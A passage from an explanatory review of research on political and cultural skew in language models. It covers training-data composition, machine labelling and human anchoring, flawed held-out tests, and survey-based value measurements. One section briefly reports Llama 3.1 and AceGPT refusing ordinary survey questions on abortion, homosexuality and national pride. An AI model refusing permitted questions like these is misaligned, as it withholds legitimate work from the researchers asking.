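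*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) also suggests that the content of the preference data matters more than the training stage. In OLMo 3.1's ordinary chatbot, a preference for harmless options stayed flat until DPO and then jumped. In a related OLMo 3 model built for reasoning, the preference stayed near the base model's level throughout training. The chatbot's preference data ranked responses by the assistant's conduct, while the reasoning model's data ranked them by the quality of their reasoning.

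*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any other study to tracing political opinions through a whole training process. The researchers used language models to sort samples of the training data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
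|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The imbalance alone does not prove that the pretraining data is skewed, since nobody knows the ratio in everything people have written. But political material was scarcer and much more one-sided in the post-training data than in the pretraining data. The researchers also tested the model at each stage on 239 policy statements from European voting guides. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished chatbot, for example towards more social welfare and environmental protection, though less consistently.

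Across eight policy areas, the base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining data. After the model was trained on example answers, its stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the examples. All the datasets lean the same way in all eight areas, so almost any of them would correlate with almost any stage of the model. The correlations therefore cannot show which data caused the stances. Ceron and colleagues themselves describe the link as an association rather than a cause.

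Checkpoints show when a leaning appears, but as the 52% example illustrates, it can become visible long after the model has learned it. To establish the cause, researchers would also need to change the data in both pretraining and post-training. They could pretrain two small models on the same text, adding state media for only one of them. They could then post-train one copy of each model on political examples that favour the government, and another copy on examples that treat political subjects neutrally. Finally, they would put the same questions to all four finished models and their checkpoints.

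If the models trained on state media stayed more favourable after either kind of post-training, their leaning would come from the text. If only the post-training made a difference, Bladon and Bent's explanation would be right. If state media made much more difference after one kind of post-training than after the other, post-training would be selecting or strengthening what the text had supplied. The questions would have to work on base models too, for instance if researchers compared the probabilities of two complete statements, as Yahia and colleagues did. A cheaper version of the experiment could train an existing base model further on state media. Waight and colleagues chose a model small enough to train this way on a single graphics processor, so a university could afford it, though the result might not hold for the largest commercial models.

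## What happens when AI models supply the labels

A chatbot can also pick up leanings from another model, because developers now use models for much of the labelling and rating that people used to do. A model may label examples alone or suggest labels for a person to accept or correct. It may also compare a chatbot's answers and choose the better one, which supplies preference data for post-training.

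### How common each practice is

Companies rarely disclose how they label their data, so the best evidence comes from research papers and public datasets. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science. Eighty-five recommended the practice, at least under certain conditions, and 48 of those disregarded the need to validate the model's labels. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined actual use, searching leading journals for studies that had measured social concepts by prompting a language model. It found none from 2022, and none in the top sociology journals up to September 2025.

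AI models already supply a large share of the labels in some public preference data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one mixture of about 796,000 examples drawn from many sources. GPT-4 labelled at least 45% of them, while the largest set labelled by hired people makes up 14%.

It is harder to say how often people check a model's labels. Munir and colleagues describe a "profound" shift from people writing labels to people auditing them, but their review identifies themes and does not count projects. In one case, *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), people verified only 101 labels, about 4% of the dataset. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled a small "gold" set of preferences, and models were used to extend it.

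Model output also enters datasets without the developer's knowledge. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers. Forty-four had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model, and six of those 44 had kept such answers and treated them like any others. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Workers have less reason to use a model when they only need to click a label, so the problem may be smaller for labelling tasks of that kind.

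### One judgement in place of many

Annotators have different habits, which partly cancel out in a large team. Suppose the share of comments a person labels offensive typically differs by 10 percentage points from the average for the target population. If 100 randomly chosen people divide the comments equally, the dataset's share will typically be off by 10/√100, or 1 point. If one person labels everything, the typical error is 10 points. A model that labels everything is in the same position as that one person, because its habits affect every label.

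Using several models helps less if they have similar biases. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 assign themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the majority labels of five human annotators, and Llama had 0.44, but Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Random mistakes in the human labels may explain some of the difference, but the models may also have interpreted the themes similarly to each other and differently from the annotators.

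Even fairly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions if a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. Baumann and colleagues collected 13 million labels from 18 models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The conclusion differed from the one supported by the original labels about 31% of the time for the largest models and about half the time for the smallest. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real difference. More accurate models did better, so newer ones would probably reduce the risk, but high accuracy did not eliminate it. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could account for.

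### Whose judgements the models resemble

In *The Ghost Annotator* (June 2026), a content-moderation study, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues asked which annotators a model most resembles. They tested four small models from the Qwen and Llama families on four datasets. They measured how unexpected each annotator's labels were, given the model's predictions, and built a profile of the model from posts on which its label matched none of the human labels. They then calculated what share of each demographic group was among the quarter of annotators closest to the model. If group made no difference, each share would be about 25%.

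All the annotators in this comparison came from Davani and colleagues' 21-country dataset, the only one of the four with a good balance of backgrounds.

| Group | Models profiled on the other three datasets | Models profiled on the 21-country data |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18 to 30, Sub-Saharan Africa | 21–22% | 13–27% |
| Women aged 30 to 50, Oceania | 28–29% | 29–35% |

When Lai and colleagues profiled the models on the other three datasets, young African men were always the least similar to them of ten groups, and Oceanian women the most similar. They call this pattern robust and suggest that pretraining text causes it, although they did not vary any training data.

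The evidence is weaker than its consistency suggests. The African group had 169 men, so the shortfall from 25% is about six people. A random group of that size would be at least as far from 25% about three times in ten, and one of the ten groups had to come last. Every comparison used the same annotators, so any quirk of that sample would recur across models and datasets. When the four models were profiled on the 21-country data, the African men came last for only two of them.

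The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no annotator had chosen. Developers who have people check only the items a model is unsure about could miss such cases.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a missing group may not restore that group's views. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from the World Values Survey. Over 95% of Iraqi respondents trusted their families completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. The model GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both countries. Giving models a group's real answers to related questions usually improved their predictions, but this requires surveying the group first.

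Munir and colleagues' critique centres on this loss of human views. They argue that people who once interpreted the data now check a model's interpretation instead, and that some projects leave them out entirely. Models then validate data for other models, and a person who disagrees has little chance to affect the result. In one of their examples, language models underestimate subtle insults to disabled people that members of the community flag.

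The argument is persuasive for questions of opinion, but the review does not measure how many views are lost when a model does the labelling. The loss depends partly on the method the model replaces, since a majority vote among three similar annotators may already have excluded the same people.

### People who check a model's suggestions

Human review may be a weaker safeguard than it seems because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency called *anchoring*. Schroeder and colleagues measured it in an experiment with 410 annotators. Some saw the New York excerpts alone, while others also saw GPT-4's suggested labels, as text or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each excerpt.

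| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that most annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions thus roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that won a majority. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the conversations. For example, the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data applied to four excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

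Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have pointed out themes that the annotators had overlooked, so agreement with GPT-4 does not make the new labels worse. But the labels can no longer be used to test the model independently. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers measured it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The task had correct answers, and the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures count.

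Suppose a model misapplies such a rule in 100 of 1,000 labels. At that rate, checkers would correct 31 and leave 69, all wrong in the same way. If the model had instead made 100 random slips with digits, checkers would leave only 18. Checking would then work best on the mistakes that skew the data least.

Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This made them accept more wrong suggestions but also reject fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the other half). A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so the choice of checkers can matter even when the answers are factual. Because every participant saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many errors people would have made without them.

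### Models that learn from other models

Developers often use a large model's labels to train a smaller one. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, was trained on Llama 3's scores for educational value. The large model is called the *teacher* and the small one the *student*. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the student can't predict them and may become more accurate than the teacher. But if the teacher always treats a harmless dialect word as an insult, the student can learn to do the same. Any test that uses the teacher's labels as the right answers will then count this mistake as correct.

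The risk seems greater for matters of opinion. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhuoyan Li and others in which models trained on machine-made data did worse on more subjective tasks.

Preference training offers a more direct comparison. In their August 2026 paper, Jian and colleagues trained five starting models on preferences recorded by people and, separately, on those recorded by a GPT model. They used two training methods, DPO and GRPO, with the same settings for both kinds of data. They then compared the models' simulated answers to 160 survey questions with real answers from 59 countries.

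In most comparisons, the model trained on human preferences was at least as accurate as its counterpart. But neither kind of data generally improved accuracy, so the model trained on human preferences mostly kept the accuracy it started with. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the original preferences were about how helpful and harmless answers were, not about national values.

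The results for fairness between countries were mixed. Human preferences often gave more even accuracy, but GPT preferences sometimes did. The researchers measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores by their mean. A model that scored 0.50 for every country would count as perfectly even, although a model with scores from 0.65 to 0.75 would serve every country better. More even accuracy is therefore an advantage only if accuracy does not fall.

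### Where machine labels work well

Machine labels are easiest to justify when the task is largely factual and experts can check the results. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what language researchers report about their annotators, such as their number, training and pay. Experts labelled 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements, at a cost of about €6,300 in staff time. The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the final labels about as well as the experts had agreed with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606, compared with 0.585).

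The model then labelled 1,603 more papers. Having the experts label them would have cost about €250,000, at roughly €150 per paper. The researchers had left 20 papers out of the test, including some whose structure the experts could not agree on, so the model may have been less reliable on complicated papers.

Models are also consistent. *TaP* (2025) compared how people and models chose between pairs of chatbot answers to 300 prompts. People agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, people and models agreed about 80% to 90% of the time, and models agreed with each other over 90% of the time. However, high agreement among models, as among human annotators, can come from a shared bias.

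Machine labels can also reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a simple classifier learned from 500 human preference labels and then labelled more data. Chatbots trained on its labels did about as well as chatbots trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of the original labels. Chatbots trained on the whole original dataset usually did better.

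Adding machine labels to human ones does not always help, though. Baumann and colleagues found that researchers who used only 100 human labels would wrongly report an effect about 10% of the time. Combining human and machine labels without a statistical correction raised this to between 30% and 40%. Corrections reduced these errors, but some made researchers miss far more real effects.

A developer who uses machine labels should therefore set aside a random sample for testing and have people label it without seeing the model's suggestions. Those people should be experts or members of the target population, depending on the question. Adding extra items about small groups would let the developer report the model's errors on each group separately.

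## How far the tests of skew can be trusted

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of training. They collect and label one dataset, then split it at random, perhaps using 80% for training and 20% for testing. This can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't reveal skew, because both parts are missing the same groups and reflect the same annotators' habits.

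Suppose most of a forum's users mean a certain word as an insult, but a tenth write in a dialect where it is praise. A company's test set has 1,000 comments with the word, 100 of them in the dialect. Its annotators don't know the dialect and label all 1,000 comments offensive. A model trained on the same annotators' labels also calls every comment offensive, so it matches the test labels perfectly even though it is wrong about the 100 dialect comments.

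| | Accuracy on the company's labels | Accuracy on what the writers meant |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 100% | 90% |
| A model that understands the dialect | 90% | 100% |

The test would lead the company to reject the better model. If the company had collected no comments in the dialect, both models would score 100%, and the test could not distinguish them.

### Which countries language datasets represent

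Developers who want a test set for a particular country often won't find one. For *AtlasNLP* (August 2026), Nwatu, Amare and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, for papers that introduced or extended a dataset. Language models extracted the details, and people checked samples. This produced 13,462 dataset records, one per contribution.

Only 2,447 of the records (18.2%) clearly identify a country that the data represent. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4% of all links between records and countries. Of 197 countries, 39 have no records and 121 have ten or fewer. The researchers also sorted the datasets into 30 tasks, such as translation and question answering. They found no datasets for 79.2% of the possible combinations of country and task.

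A dataset's language, like a web page's, is a poor guide to its country. Brazil and Portugal together account for about 69% of the Portuguese records that name a country, so a good score on a "Portuguese" test may be weak evidence that a model works well in Mozambique. Institutions abroad also produce many of the datasets. In 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, most records about the country involved no institution based there. For Egypt, only 11% of records involved a local institution. A foreign university can still hire local annotators, so this does not show that the labels are wrong.

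These counts cover datasets of all kinds, not just test sets, and leave out datasets that companies or governments released without a paper in the archive. Like the unplaced web documents, the unplaced records are more often in English (70.7%, compared with 49.9% of those with a clear country). Many may be American or British, in which case the counts understate the true concentration.

### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

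To test a model's opinions, researchers can use questions and answers from existing surveys. The World Values Survey, for example, has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics since 1981. Researchers put the same questions to a model, often many times, and check which country's answers are closest to the model's. This avoids relying on a few annotators' idea of what a country thinks, but the result depends on how closeness is measured.

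Suppose that a question has five options, numbered 1 to 5. Half of a country's people choose 1 and half choose 5, while a model always chooses 3. Three common measures give very different results:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | Average answers | 0, a perfect match |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | The probability of each option, ignoring the order of the options | Infinite, because the model never gives an answer that people gave |
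| Wasserstein distance | How far answers would have to move along the scale to make the distributions identical | 0.5, halfway between a perfect match and the worst possible one |

For a scale with K options, the Wasserstein distance is

```
distance = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of |F_people(k) − F_model(k)| / (K − 1)
```

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. In the example, each of the four differences is 0.5, so the distance is 2/4. This measure suits opinion scales because answering 4 instead of 5 counts as a smaller error than answering 1 instead of 5.

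The way a researcher draws answers from the model can matter even more. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked a Mistral model to explain its reasoning before answering. When the program chose words at random according to the model's probabilities, the mean squared difference between the model's answers and Americans' was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When it always chose the most probable word, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. This is probably partly because a single answer has to be one of the options, whereas an average over many runs can fall between them, as a national average does.

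A model can also match people's average answers while combining them in ways that people don't. Someone who wants religion to have a stronger role in society may, for example, also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers went together, then compared the patterns. No two countries in the comparison were more than 0.95 apart on this measure, but Mistral was 1.62 from the American pattern in the setting where its average answers matched best.

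### Small changes of format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models' survey answers stay the same when the format changes in ways that should not matter. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either the number or the full text of an answer. Changes in format alone often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

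A second experiment had the models rate job applicants' cover letters instead of asking them directly about values. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The 600 pairs of letters covered six cultural dimensions. The table gives the researchers' effect sizes, based on differences between average ratings.

| What changed | Dimensions with a significant effect (p < 0.05) | Largest effect |
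|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 3 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 5 of 6 | 0.09 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | 0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 3 of 6 | 0.77 |

Not all of these changes are trivial. A career coach might reasonably judge a letter differently from a hiring manager, and reasoning can improve an answer. But a researcher who tried only one format would not know how much the result depended on that format.

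Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and others that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The original test had forced the model to choose. With four options and no neutral one, GPT-4o again seemed to favour some countries. When the researchers added "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. This weakens the claim that the model has a deep-seated ranking of lives, but it doesn't prove that the model has no leaning. Post-training may have taught it to choose the neutral option whenever there is one, and a leaning could still affect a task that requires a choice, such as picking one of two applicants.

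Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models the ten questions behind a well-known map of the world's values, whose axes run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. They repeated each question with different random numbers and with 30 versions of the instructions. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), this noise was larger than the spread between models. That share may be somewhat high, because they added the two sources of noise together, which overstates the total if they are independent. Changing the tone of the instructions to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries.

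The broad result was more reliable. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that the researchers could place were in the self-expression half of the map, as in earlier studies, even though four came from China. Tests like this can therefore indicate the general direction of a model's skew, at least for questions in English, but not which country it is closest to.

The other two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 refused to judge abortion and homosexuality under all 30 versions, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused to answer a question about national pride. Such questions help to separate cultures on the map, and dropping them would limit the test to less controversial questions.

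Some tests are less sensitive to format. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversed the order of its options and found that models' average scores changed by only about 0.03. With fixed options, scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93, so the models' ranking barely changed. Researchers therefore need to check how sensitive each test is to format.

### Models that do not fit their own countries

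Even a stable distance can mislead, because some countries' answers are easier to match than others'. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, published in September, had three models answer as 63 *personas*, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model answered one question 100 times per persona: how important is God in your life, from 1 to 10? The researchers compared the answers with those of real people who fitted the description. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was missing from that round of the survey. These are the average Wasserstein distances:

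| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland, 11 billion parameters) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (United States, 12 billion) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China, 4 billion) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model fitted its own country best, and Qwen fitted China worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute Bielik's and Gemma's low distances for China partly to how the survey answers were distributed. Just over half of Chinese respondents answered 1, while American answers were spread across the scale, with 39% at 10.

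A low distance for China is weak evidence that a model understands Chinese opinion. China's average was 2.8, so a program that answered 1 for every Chinese person would have a distance of about (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.20, as good as Gemma's. The American average was 6.7, so a program that always answered 10, the most common American answer, would have a distance of about (10 − 6.7)/9 = 0.37, worse than all three models.

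Qwen did badly because it mostly answered 7 or 8, even for Chinese personas. The researchers suspect that raters in post-training had preferred respectful answers about religion, but they did not test this. They also write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, which is hard to reconcile with their numbers, because it would put Gemma at least (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47 from Chinese respondents, not 0.199. The study is a good counterexample to the idea that models always favour their home country, but it can't show how often they do, because it covers only one question, three countries and models of unequal size.

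Tests of skew can also mislead when a model gives nearly the same answers for everyone. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension. A country with moderate views will then seem well represented, even if the model has learned nothing specific about it.

### A skew without a known cause

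*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (January 2026) compared ten models on 100 prompts that gave no good reason to prefer one place to another. One prompt asked whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK. Each model's score is the number of prompts out of every ten on which it picked a side instead of declining or calling the options equal. GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 9.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest, at 2.5.

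The models clearly behaved differently, but the score does not show which places they chose. A model that always picked the British candidate would score 10, and so would one that chose at random. Many prompts also required a one-word answer, so a model could score well partly by ignoring that instruction. The researchers tested each prompt only once per model, between July and September 2024, and all the models now have successors.

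The study also can't explain the differences, because it compares finished models. Its conclusion attributes them to training data and post-training, although its discussion says establishing causes was beyond its scope. A developer could lower a model's score by training it to decline such questions, without changing which places it favours when it does choose.

Some regional patterns may not come from training data. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models requests that had nothing to do with place, such as writing a metaphor about time. Without information about the user, Llama 3.1 mentioned the country being tested in 0.04% of its answers. When the instructions and a user profile both named the user's country, it did so in 31.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0% of its answers with the profile alone.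 Commercial chatbots often receive such details without the user seeing them, so a tester who finds too many references to one country should check the hidden instructions before blaming the data.

### What makes a test informative

Whether a result counts as skew depends on the target population, so a tester should state that population first. A chatbot for Danish schools that answers as Danes do may be working as intended, while the same answers could be a fault in a chatbot for Egypt.

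The labels should then come from the people concerned. In the forum example, the company could ask dialect speakers to label the 100 comments in their dialect. Measured against their labels, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 90% overall and to zero on those comments. The company should publish both numbers, since an overall accuracy of 90% might otherwise seem to reflect only ordinary errors.

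For opinion questions, testers should also vary the wording, the order of the options and whether there is a neutral option, then report the range of results and count refusals separately. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the method in advance, which makes it harder to pick the format that gives the most striking answer.

Researchers have to change the data and repeat the test to find out where a skew comes from. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik further on 1,180 examples of how five American groups typically answered questions unrelated to religion. Its distance from those groups on the question about God fell by 16.8% on average, but its distance from Chinese personas rose by 50%. The average change across all the personas outside the five groups was not statistically significant, so an overall score would have hidden the increase for Chinese personas.

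Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the data more systematically. They chose survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained models on paraphrases of these questions, using 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% Democratic, and then tested the models on the original questions. Of a Llama model's answers that matched either party's, 72% were Democratic after training on a 60% Democratic mixture, and 26% after training on a 40% mixture. Only the mixture differed, so it very probably caused the change.

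Yet when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect usually reversed, so more Democratic examples in training made the models look *less* Democratic. The models seem to have learned which option numbers to choose as well as which opinions. Shuffling the options during training and testing would help to separate the two.
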